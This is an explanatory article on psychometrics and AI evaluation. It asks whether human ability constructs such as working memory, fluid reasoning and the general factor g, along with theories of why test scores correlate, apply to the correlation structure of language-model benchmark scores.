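# Whether human ability constructs and their correlations carry over to language models

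## What an ability construct is and what it would mean for one to carry over

An ability construct is an attribute that psychologists cannot observe directly and so infer from how people perform on tests. Working memory, for example, is the ability to hold a limited amount of information in mind while using or changing it. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems that a person cannot answer from stored knowledge. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them.

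Researchers now use the same names for what language models do. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numerical weights, that developers train on text to predict what comes next. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's result is usually the percentage of correct answers. Researchers who call that percentage a measure of "reasoning" are interpreting it as evidence of a construct, but the evidence for human constructs includes more than percentages of correct answers.

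### How psychologists infer a construct

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the logic that psychologists still follow. It defines a construct as a "postulated attribute of people", and its main example is an invented test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1. At 1 the two scores rise together in a straight line, and at 0 they have no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. It also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, which supports the anxiety reading. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition reading harder to defend. Cronbach and Meehl called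 the whole set of expected relations a nomological network, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network.

Tests of one attribute should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) made it a formal requirement that they correlate less with tests of other attributes (discriminant validity). The paper's classic example of failure is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states, which is close to what psychologists now call theory of mind. The three correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of mental alertness. The data therefore did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability,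 even though the items looked sensible.

Working memory does better. Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, analysed data from 262 adults who took four kinds of task:

- complex span: memorising a list while doing an unrelated task between the items
- updating: keeping several items in mind and changing them as instructions arrive
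- recall n-back: recalling what came a set number of steps earlier in a running sequence
- binding: remembering which item went with which, such as a letter with a colour

These tasks do not look much alike, but the first three kinds correlated 0.80 to 0.92 with one another once the analysis had separated what tasks of each kind had in common from the noise of single tests. Binding fitted under the same general working-memory factor as those three. That factor correlated 0.83 with fluid reasoning. It correlated −0.13 and −0.12 with the ability to suppress a misleading response, as measured on two tasks, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

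The near-zero results matter somewhat because one theory treats working memory as controlled attention and predicted a substantial relation instead. But they are weaker evidence of distinctness than they seem, because the two measures of suppression did not correlate with each other either (0.008), so there may be no single ability of suppression for working memory to be distinct from. The 0.83 also does not show that working memory produces fluid reasoning. As *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* points out, training on a working-memory task may improve performance on that task but has no sizable effect on measures of intelligence.

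### Factors, loadings and fit

A correlation matrix is a table that gives the correlation between every pair of tests in a set. For human ability tests, these correlations are nearly always positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, for example, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations were positive. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation across a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists have long disagreed about why the positive manifold exists.

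To describe such a matrix compactly, researchers use a latent factor, an unobserved variable that a statistical model uses to account for the correlations. The simplest version has one factor:

score on test *i* = λᵢ × F + eᵢ

Here F is the examinee's standing on the factor and eᵢ is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. The number λᵢ is the loading, the strength of the relation between the test and the factor. If all scores and F have a variance of 1, and the e terms are unrelated to F and to each other, then the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings. Take three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6:

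| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 2 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Test 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about half. In real human batteries, the largest factor accounts for a similar share, which Ilić and Gignac put at 40 to 50%. When all the tests in a battery load on a single factor, that factor is called a general factor. Psychologists call the general factor in humans *g*.

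In practice, researchers start with the correlations and estimate the loadings from them. With only three tests, a good fit is very weak evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test makes the one-factor model easier to refute. If the new test has a loading of 0.5, the model predicts that it will correlate 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with tests 1, 2 and 3. If tests 3 and 4 actually correlate 0.60, one factor is not enough. Those two tests have something else in common (perhaps both use numbers), and the model needs a second, narrower factor to account for it.

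Exploratory factor analysis looks for a structure of this kind in the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, as Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023) explain in *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, the researcher fixes the number of factors and which tests load on which beforehand, then checks how closely the correlations that the model implies match the observed ones. Two fit indices appear in most reports. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit for each degree of freedom, that is, for each way in which the data could have contradicted the model:

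RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / ((N − 1) × df)]

The χ² statistic grows with the mismatch, df is the degrees of freedom, and N is the number of examinees. The index is zero if χ² is below df. Wilhelm and colleagues fitted a model of working memory and fluid reasoning to data from 262 people. Its χ² was 174.77 with 118 degrees of freedom, which gives an index of 0.043. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than a baseline in which no test correlates with any other. Its maximum is 1, and the same model reached 0.978.

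Researchers usually accept a model if its CFI is at least 0.95 and its RMSEA is at most 0.06. They trust these cutoffs too much. The cutoffs come from simulations of three-factor models with 15 items, as Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025) note in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, and both indices also vary with sample size and the size of the loadings. The two indices can also disagree. When Wilhelm and colleagues replaced three separate task factors with a single one, the CFI was 0.974, well within its cutoff, but the RMSEA rose to 0.076, above its cutoff. Many published models have an even higher RMSEA. It was above 0.08 in about 36% of the 1,011 models that Goretzko and colleagues collected from one assessment journal.

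Even an excellent fit does not show which factor structure is correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, compares two factor models of four test items. One has two correlated abilities, and the other has a general factor behind all four items plus two specific factors. With suitable loadings, both models imply identical correlations among the items, so no amount of response data can distinguish them.

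### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the standard map of human abilities, draws on decades of factor analysis of human tests. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form as a hierarchy with *g* at the top, 17 broad abilities below it, and more than 70 narrow abilities below those. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, short-term working memory, comprehension-knowledge, visual processing and processing speed. Induction is one of the narrow abilities under fluid reasoning.

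Their meta-analysis is a good test of the map, at least for the eight cognitive abilities and five mathematics skills it covers. It pooled 47,231 correlations from 122 published test batteries. Every average correlation was positive, and tests of each broad cognitive ability correlated most strongly with other tests of the same ability. So the human pattern has two parts, positive correlations throughout (the positive manifold) and clusters of stronger correlations within it. Language-model scores could show either part without the other.

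According to McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, the name "CHC theory" began as a convenient way to group theorists who disagreed about the top of the hierarchy. John Horn regarded *g* as a statistical abstraction, while John Carroll thought it might reflect something biological. McGrew therefore separates psychometric *g*, the factor that comes out of the analysis, from theoretical *g*, the still unidentified brain mechanism that would produce it. A general factor in language models would correspond only to psychometric *g*.

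### Three claims about language models

CHC labels are easy to attach to benchmarks, but a label is a judgement about content that the scores have to support. Ilić and Gignac, for example, assigned HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, to fluid reasoning. One item describes a woman with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath, and asks for the most plausible continuation. Arguably this draws on everyday knowledge at least as much as on solving new problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the old standard that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with scores on benchmarks for other things.

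Saying that working memory "carries over" to language models can mean at least three things. The level claim is that models score well on human tests of working memory. The structure claim is that their scores relate to one another, and to scores on other tests, as human scores do. The process claim is that the same kind of process produces the scores in models and humans. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a similar progression from describing a model's behaviour, to matching human response patterns, to explaining human cognition, and argues that each step needs additional evidence.

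High scores do not establish the structure claim, because averages and correlations are separate facts. Suppose people average 70% on each of two working-memory tests. Four models score 85, 95, 85 and 95 on one test, and 85, 85, 95 and 95 on the other. Every model beats the human average on both, yet the correlation between the tests across the four models is exactly zero. Nothing in these data suggests a common ability behind the two tests. A single model is worse off still, since one examinee's pair of scores has no correlation at all. (Reading even the levels as amounts of the same ability presupposes measurement invariance, meaning that examinees of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to.)

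*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) reports that human questionnaires designed around several factors often lose that structure when researchers give them to language models. The factors that emerge follow the direction in which the items are scored rather than the intended constructs. This is a reason for caution about using human instruments on models, but it does not settle the question for ability tests, where answers are right or wrong and a habit of agreeing with statements matters less.

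A human-like structure would not establish the process claim either. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site, where the top models are those trained on the site. The rankings are perfectly stable, but they measure memorisation. The same could happen with three leaked benchmarks, for coding, mathematics and logic, if models differed in how much of the leaked material they trained on. Models with more exposure would do better on all three. The correlations could be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, exactly as in a human matrix, but the factor would be exposure to the answers.

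The absence of a correlation also doesn't show that models lack human-like working memory. If every model held the same amount of information in the same human-like way, there would be no differences in working memory to make their scores correlate.

The correlation matrix cannot supply evidence for the process claim. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers. If the errors on a mathematics test mostly come from misreading the questions, a low score is poor evidence of weak mathematics. Lin adds a stricter condition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, that the attribute must exist in the examinee and that changes in it must cause changes in the score. Lin lists next-token prediction, which produces text one small piece at a time, as a rival to the process that a test presupposes. But prediction is the network's task, and a network might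 perform it partly by holding and updating information much as a person does. Researchers can investigate this more directly in models than in people, because they can change a model's training and see which scores change.

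## Why human abilities correlate, and what each explanation predicts for models

Psychologists have proposed several explanations of the positive manifold, and five are relevant here. They were developed for people, but most are abstract enough to apply to anything that takes tests, including a language model. In each explanation, the cause must vary between examinees. Having a brain made of neurons cannot alone explain why people with large vocabularies also tend to be good at puzzles, because every human has one.

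### One common cause

The oldest explanation dates from 1904. In *General Intelligence*, Spearman took boys at an English preparatory school of 37 pupils and compared their results in four subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. All the correlations were positive, from 0.40 (music with pitch discrimination) to 0.83 (classics with French). They also formed what Spearman called a hierarchy. In a table with the six measures ordered from classics down to music, the correlations shrank fairly steadily along every row and column.

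A single common cause would produce such a hierarchy. If each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings on that cause, the correlations of any two tests with all the others should stand in a constant ratio. In Spearman's table, classics correlates 0.66 with pitch and 0.63 with music, and English correlates 0.54 with pitch and 0.51 with music. The ratio of the music correlation to the pitch correlation is therefore nearly the same for classics (0.95) and English (0.94). Mathematics departs from this pattern with a ratio of 1.13, though some scatter is inevitable with so few boys.

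Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw, in different amounts, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open what the function was, but later suggested a kind of mental energy. Other psychologists have suggested processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues reviewed these candidates in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) and found that none was generally accepted as the single cause.

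### Many small causes

Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that test scores can correlate in the pattern Spearman attributed to a general factor even when there is no such factor. Thomson described ten imaginary tests, each scored by adding up certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test. The other 36 counted towards several tests, but never more than five, so no die was common to all ten. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys taking the tests, and the resulting correlations met Spearman's own criterion for a general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand examinees to tell this arrangement from one with a real general factor. He concluded that the mathematics left open whether general ability exists.

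Thomson later turned the counterexample into a theory. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951), he proposed that every test samples from a very large pool of elements, which he called bonds. A bond is a very simple part of whatever causes performance, and may be inherited or learned.

The correlation between two tests follows from how much their samples overlap. Suppose the pool has N elements, and people differ on each of them independently, with variance v. Test 1 uses each element with probability p₁ and test 2 with probability p₂, and the two selections are independent. Then test 1 uses about p₁N elements, test 2 uses about p₂N, and about p₁p₂N elements appear in both. If a score is the sum of the elements that the test uses, the two variances are p₁Nv and p₂Nv. The covariance comes only from the shared elements, so it is p₁p₂Nv. Dividing it by the square root of the product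 of the variances gives the correlation:

r = p₁p₂Nv / √(p₁Nv × p₂Nv) = √(p₁p₂)

With 100 elements, a test that samples a proportion of 0.25 uses 25 of them and a test that samples 0.64 uses 64. The two tests share about 16 elements, which gives a correlation of about 16 / √(25 × 64) = 0.40.

A one-factor model with loadings of 0.5 and 0.8 gives the same correlation of 0.40, and those loadings are the square roots of 0.25 and 0.64. The sampling model therefore reproduces a general factor even though none of its elements is a general ability. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later comparison of the two models, calls them statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

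Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that the theory assumes what it should explain, because the proportions are loadings under another name and an element that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability. This is a fair complaint about the 1951 version, but it has less force against the dice, since none of them helped with more than half the tests. Tredoux also objects that solving a complex problem takes steps in the right order, which calling up more elements does not supply. This second objection seems better to methodical readers of the theory than to its admirers.

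Van der Maas and colleagues list three older objections to Thomson's theory, from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests load highly on *g*. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate more than similar ones like repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards. Third, brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, whereas losing widely shared elements should impair many. The last objection is weaker if the elements form linked clusters, as Thomson thought verbal ones did, because local damage could then remove one cluster. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the theory despite such difficulties.

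Independent causes can produce correlations even if they are few and their effects vary in degree. McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, simulated ten tests that depended on eight unrelated abilities to varying degrees. When each ability was as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the average correlation was zero. When each ability pushed nearly all scores in the same direction, the average correlation was 0.72, and in 90 of 100 simulated batteries a standard analysis found only one factor. Several independent causes can therefore look like one if each has a consistent direction of effect across tests.

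### A shared bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, keeps the idea of overlap but drops random sampling. According to the theory, many kinds of tests draw on the same limited set of executive processes, which direct attention and keep the goal in mind. Each test also needs processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes. Strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in the other. For example, a large vocabulary doesn't help someone who has lost track of the question. The chance of solving an item is therefore roughly the chance that the executive processes succeed multiplied by the chance that the specific ones do.

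Suppose half of the examinees pass the executive stage 50% of the time and the other half always pass it. At each test's specific stage, half succeed 60% of the time and half always succeed, and an examinee's success rate at one stage is independent of their rates at the others. Multiplying the executive and specific rates gives the expected score on each test, and the scores on two tests then correlate 0.62. If the weaker half improves from 50% to 90% at the executive stage, the correlation drops to 0.04, because examinees now differ much less at the stage the tests share.

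The theory therefore predicts a stronger general factor among people with low scores. Some studies have found this, but van der Maas and colleagues note that the finding does not replicate consistently.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, which they call mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated and help one another develop. Better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make memory more efficient. The model comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

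growth of ability *i* = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Kᵢ is its capacity, the level it would reach without help. The coupling mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when each ability equals its own capacity plus the help from the others. With two abilities and the same coupling m in both directions (below 1, or growth never stops), that means:

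x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁

Substituting one equation into the other gives the final levels:

x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂) / (1 − m²) and x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁) / (1 − m²)

Now let the two capacities vary independently across people, with equal variance v. Each final level contains both capacities, so the levels correlate although the capacities do not. Their covariance is 2mv / (1 − m²)², and each has variance (1 + m²)v / (1 − m²)². The correlation is therefore:

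r = 2m / (1 + m²)

With m = 0.2 this is 0.4 / 1.04, or about 0.38.

Weak couplings produce larger correlations when there are many abilities. Two abilities with a coupling of 0.05 would correlate at only 0.10. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated sixteen abilities, each helping all the others at that strength, and found correlations close to 0.5, which a one-factor model fitted well. They then put the abilities in four groups, with couplings of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. This produced four group factors under a general one, so mutualism can also produce clusters like those in the CHC hierarchy.

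The model also changes the meaning of a high loading. An ability may have a high loading because it helps many others or because many others help it, and factor analysis cannot distinguish between the two.

The model's mathematics is sounder than the evidence for its couplings. As the previous section noted, training adults on a working-memory task has no sizable effect on measures of their intelligence. This counts against strong mutual help between abilities, but the model is mainly about development, and the couplings could be stronger in childhood.

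### Reasoning that turns into knowledge

In Raymond Cattell's 1963 investment theory, fluid reasoning helps people acquire vocabulary, facts and school skills, so those who reason well end up knowing more if they have similar opportunities. Knowledge of two unrelated subjects then correlates because people used the same reasoning ability to learn both. If knowledge of each subject correlates 0.6 with fluid reasoning and the two have nothing else in common, they correlate 0.36 with each other.

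Investment would explain why, among single tests, those of vocabulary and general knowledge tend to have the highest loadings on *g*, even though the broad fluid-reasoning factor is often indistinguishable from *g*. On this account, a vocabulary score reflects years of reasoning about what words mean. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) discuss this pattern at length in *More than “just 1 g”?*, but prefer another explanation, that any one reasoning test captures only part of fluid reasoning.

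The direct evidence for investment is poor. A 2004 study by Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle, which Sarraf and colleagues describe as perhaps the most thorough test of the theory, found no sign that people had invested their fluid ability in their acquired abilities. Defenders have answered that education contributes too, which is surely true, but adding it makes the theory harder to refute.

### What genes add to the argument

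If one biological cause lay behind all the tests, the same genetic variants should be associated with high scores on all of them. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) checked this using seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. The researchers estimated how strongly variants across the genome were associated with each score, then used those estimates to calculate the genetic correlation between each pair of tests. A high genetic correlation means that variants associated with better scores on one test tend to be associated with better scores on the other.

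The genetic correlations were all positive, ranging from 0.14 to 0.87. They averaged 0.53, while the correlations between the test scores themselves averaged 0.23. A single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58.4% of the genetic variance in the tests, with a standard error of 4.8 points. It accounted for 95% of the genetic variance in a test in which people alternate between numbers and letters in order, but 9% in reaction time. Four different tests in a Scottish sample of 6,950 people had a similar average genetic correlation, 0.52. Both samples were British, and the main analysis included only people of European ancestry.

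Explanations other than a common cause can also account for these results. If genes alone determine the capacities of the two abilities with a coupling of 0.2, and no gene affects both capacities, a gene that raises the first capacity still raises the first ability, which then helps the second. The genetic correlation between the final abilities is again 0.38. Sampling can also explain the results if different genes affect different but overlapping sets of elements. De la Fuente and colleagues say that their findings cannot determine the cause of the positive manifold.

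The genetic evidence counts somewhat against mutualism. Tests with higher loadings on *g* also tend to be more heritable, and van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this only by letting the genetic influences on different capacities correlate slightly, which brings back a small part of the common-cause explanation.

### What could play the same part in a trained network

Language models are trained first to predict text and then, usually, on instructions and problems. Several features of this process could make scores correlate across models, even though models have no genes, do not mature, and have no schooling beyond their training data.

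The amount of training is the obvious candidate for a common cause. Models differ greatly in their number of weights and in how much text they train on, and more of both tends to help with nearly everything. If this were the only cause, the correlations would disappear among models with equal amounts of training. For example, if two benchmarks correlated 0.9 and 0.8 with the amount of training, that alone would make them correlate 0.72 with each other. If their actual correlation were 0.85, a correlation of about 0.50 would remain after adjusting for training, and it would need another explanation.

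Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that a shared network design or training objective would count as a mechanism behind a general factor, while shared training text or steady improvement over time would make the factor more of a statistical regularity. But a design or objective that is identical in every model cannot make some models better than others. It can explain why one difference between models affects so many abilities. For example, predicting varied text well takes grammar, facts and some arithmetic, so a model that predicts better will probably be better at all three. Differences in how well models predict text would then cause the differences in their scores, and the shared objective would explain why those differences appear across so many tests.

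The mix of training data could raise or lower correlations between abilities. Filtering out bad text may improve every ability at once, which would raise them. With a fixed amount of training, however, more computer code means less of something else, and that trade-off lowers correlations. In McFarland's simulations, independent causes likewise produced a positive manifold only when their effects were consistent across tests. Spearman noticed that correlations between subjects were smaller at Columbia University than at his preparatory school and only partly followed the hierarchy. He attributed this to students choosing their subjects and dividing their effort accordingly. Developers who specialise their models might weaken a general factor in the same way.

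Thomson's elements correspond fairly naturally to small components that a network learns and uses for many tasks, such as one that tracks which person a pronoun refers to. All of a model's abilities depend on one set of weights, so they probably share many of these components. This overlap makes abilities correlate across models only if the shared components work better in some models than in others.

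For process overlap, following instructions is a more plausible bottleneck in language models than "attention". A model that doesn't answer the question asked, or answers in the wrong format, loses marks on every test, even if it could otherwise solve the problems. Attention is a standard part of language models that combines information from different places in the text. Sharing a name with human attention does not make it a limited executive system.

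Skills could also build on each other during training, as mutualism requires. A network that can parse sentences can learn more from a mathematics textbook, and some mathematics may help it with physics. Investment is harder to apply to models, because a new network has random weights and so no reasoning ability to invest. Any reasoning ability it acquires comes from much the same text as its knowledge. The nearest equivalent to that initial ability may be how efficiently a network learns from each piece of text, which depends partly on its size and design.

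Each of these pairings makes a prediction that could fail:

| Explanation | Possible cause in language models | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Amount of training | Scores still correlate strongly among models with equal training |
| Sampling | Learned components that several tests use | Tests that share more components do not correlate more |
| Process overlap | Following instructions | Correlations are just as strong among models that all follow instructions almost perfectly |
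| Mutualism | Skills that help other skills develop | Improving one skill during training leaves the others unchanged |
| Investment | Efficiency of learning from text | Models that learn more efficiently early in training do not gain more knowledge later |

A failed prediction would count against the pairing, but not necessarily against the explanation. For instance, if the amount of training were not the common cause, data quality still might be. Several causes could also act together.

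Experiments on a single model are the best way to separate mutualism from a common cause. Under mutualism, with two abilities and a coupling of 0.2, raising the capacity of the first by 10 points raises the first ability by 10.4 points and the second by 2.1. If a common cause explained the correlation, a change confined to the first ability would not affect the second. Tracking the correlations during training is less informative, because the pattern mutualism produces depends on the strength of the couplings. In the simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, a common cause made the general factor grow steadily stronger, while mutualism made it either rise and then fall or level off early.

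### If the pattern recurs but the cause differs

One could argue that the cause of the correlations doesn't matter for whether a construct carries over. Psychologists have used *g* for a century without agreeing on its cause, so by this argument we could use the same term for models if their scores show the same correlations.

This is a good reply for *g* itself, because human *g* may have no single cause either. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutualism is right, *g* is an index that summarises many abilities and causes nothing, so searching for its basis in genes or the brain is pointless. A general factor in language models could be such an index too. It would still be useful for summarising scores, and perhaps for predicting how a model will do on a test it has not taken, as long as the model and the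 test resemble those used to build the index.

Finding a general factor in models would not show that psychologists' other findings about *g* apply to them. Human *g* predicts educational attainment and job performance, and those relations depend on how people learn and work. A model's score on a general factor might predict how well it does a job, but researchers would have to show that with models.

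The reply is much weaker for working memory. Van der Maas and colleagues allow that working memory may rest on identifiable brain processes even if *g* does not. If it does, those processes are part of what "working memory" means. A model can repeat a list correctly because the whole list is still in its input. It could show the same correlations as people without having to hold a limited amount of information in mind.

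## Correlations across many models: a general factor, but not the human set of abilities

Researchers began testing the structure claim in 2023, once a few dozen language models had been scored on the same benchmarks. They treated each model as an examinee and each benchmark as a test, then ran the factor analyses that psychologists run on people's test scores. Most of the studies found that scores correlate positively across models. The studies have not found the clusters of stronger correlations seen in people, though this may be due as much to the benchmarks as to the models.

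### Three factors from 29 models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. The researchers had no theory of how many factors to expect, so they chose the number using a method that weighs fit against simplicity. This gave three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of ordinary text). Together they accounted for 82% of the variance. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Reasoning and language modelling correlated only 0.22, which is not distinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

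The factor model fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples, found nearly the same three factors. This agreement is somewhat reassuring about the method, but both analyses used the same 29 language models.

The reasoning factor depends heavily on two of the 29 models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 score 3.11 and 3.58 standard deviations above the average on it, and no other model scores higher than 1.04. Calculations from the published scores show that these two models account for about 78% of the variance in "reasoning". Any test on which they did unusually well would therefore load on this factor, whatever ability the test required. The two highest loadings belong to BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Across all 29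 models, BBQ correlates 0.97 with GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that doing well on both tests depends more on working out an answer on the spot than on recalling a common one. This is possible, but the factors may also partly reflect which models were trained to follow instructions. OpenAI had trained both models to do this and to give answers that people liked, and they were the largest models in the sample with that training. Across the whole sample, instruction training correlated 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language modelling factor.

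### A much stronger general factor than in people

Ilić and Gignac had a far larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591 models after removing near-duplicates. They then assembled 12 tests, three for each of four broad abilities in CHC theory:

- fluid reasoning: HellaSwag, GSM8K and a set of elementary mathematics questions
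- quantitative knowledge: three other sets of mathematics questions
- reading and writing: two sets of questions on history passages, and Winogrande, which asks which of two nouns completes a sentence sensibly
- domain-specific knowledge: sets of questions on law and ethics, on health, and on miscellaneous facts

All 66 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. In Ilić and Gignac's final factor model, the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Every test had a loading of at least 0.64 on this factor, and the highest loading, 0.96, was for a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics.

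They give several reasons why the factor might be so strong. The first is reliability, the share of the variance in a score that is not noise. Noise weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The median reliability of the model tests was 0.97. The manual of a leading adult intelligence test reports about 0.88 for its subtests, but Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. They point out that models don't get tired or distracted, and can answer hundreds or thousands of questions per test. If human tests have a reliability of 0.78, the average human correlation of 0.475 would be about 0.61 without measurement noise, and the model average would be about 0.75. Noise would then explain nearly half of the gap between the human and model averages. With a reliability of 0.88, the human figure only rises to 0.54, and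 most of the gap remains. The average correlation among the six shortest model tests was 0.63, which is below the overall model average of 0.73 but still above the human range. This is consistent with noise explaining part of the gap.

Their second reason is that the battery is narrow and has no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. Similar tests correlate more strongly, so leaving out dissimilar ones inflates the general factor. But verbal subtests of human intelligence correlate only 0.55 to 0.60 with one another, so the narrow battery cannot be the whole explanation either.

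Nine of the battery's 12 tests are sets of questions from one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, so the battery is even narrower than it looks. Campbell and Fiske warned that tests can correlate because they share a method. A model that handles MMLU's format well, or that was trained on MMLU questions, would score higher on all nine.

The researchers also dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the total score on the test they belonged to. Developers of human tests often do this, because such a question may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. But dropping these questions favours a positive manifold. A question on which strong models do worse than weak ones will usually correlate negatively with other tests as well as its own, so removing it raises the correlations between tests.

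Suppose test A has ten questions whose scores have equal variance. Eight of them correlate 0.3 with test B and 0.2 with one another. The other two correlate −0.3 with test B, −0.2 with the eight, and 0.2 with each other. The total score on A correlates 0.46 with B. Those two questions correlate negatively with A's total, so the rule removes them, and the correlation between the tests rises to 0.55.

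This rule is unlikely to have created the positive correlations between tests, because HellaSwag kept all 10,042 of its questions and still correlates with the other tests at 0.37 to 0.95. But the 0.73 is probably somewhat too high, and the authors' reasons omit differences in model size and release date, which could produce a general factor by themselves.

### The general factor in other batteries

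If the factor came mostly from MMLU's format, it should be weaker across a set of separate benchmarks. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed two such sets from Hugging Face's public rankings. The first had scores from 3,792 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Loadings on a single factor ranged from 0.65 for TruthfulQA to 0.997 for ARC, a set of school science questions. The average squared loading is 77%, which means the factor explains 77% of the variance in scores, so a strong general factor appears even when most of the tests come from outside MMLU.

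A single factor nevertheless fit the scores poorly, with a CFI of 0.901 and an RMSEA of 0.304. When loadings are this high, the scores contain little noise, so even small mismatches can produce a high RMSEA. But the mismatches here were also large. After allowing for the general factor, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA still correlated −0.56, and MMLU and GSM8K still correlated 0.40. Federiakin suggests that the negative correlation reflects a conflict between common sense and factual accuracy. MMLU contains mathematics questions, which would explain its correlation with GSM8K. Even with both correlations added to the factor model, the RMSEA was 0.209.

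The second battery had 1,543 models and six harder benchmarks. The average squared loading was 59% with raw scores, and 54% once four of the benchmarks were adjusted for lucky guesses. The size of the general factor therefore varies considerably between batteries, as it does for people. A one-factor model came closer to fitting than in the first battery, and it fitted well after Federiakin added links between pairs of benchmarks wherever the statistics indicated that they would improve the fit. The raw scores needed five links and the adjusted scores needed four, but only two pairs were linked in both cases. Because most of the links changed with the scoring, they are not good evidence of narrower abilities.

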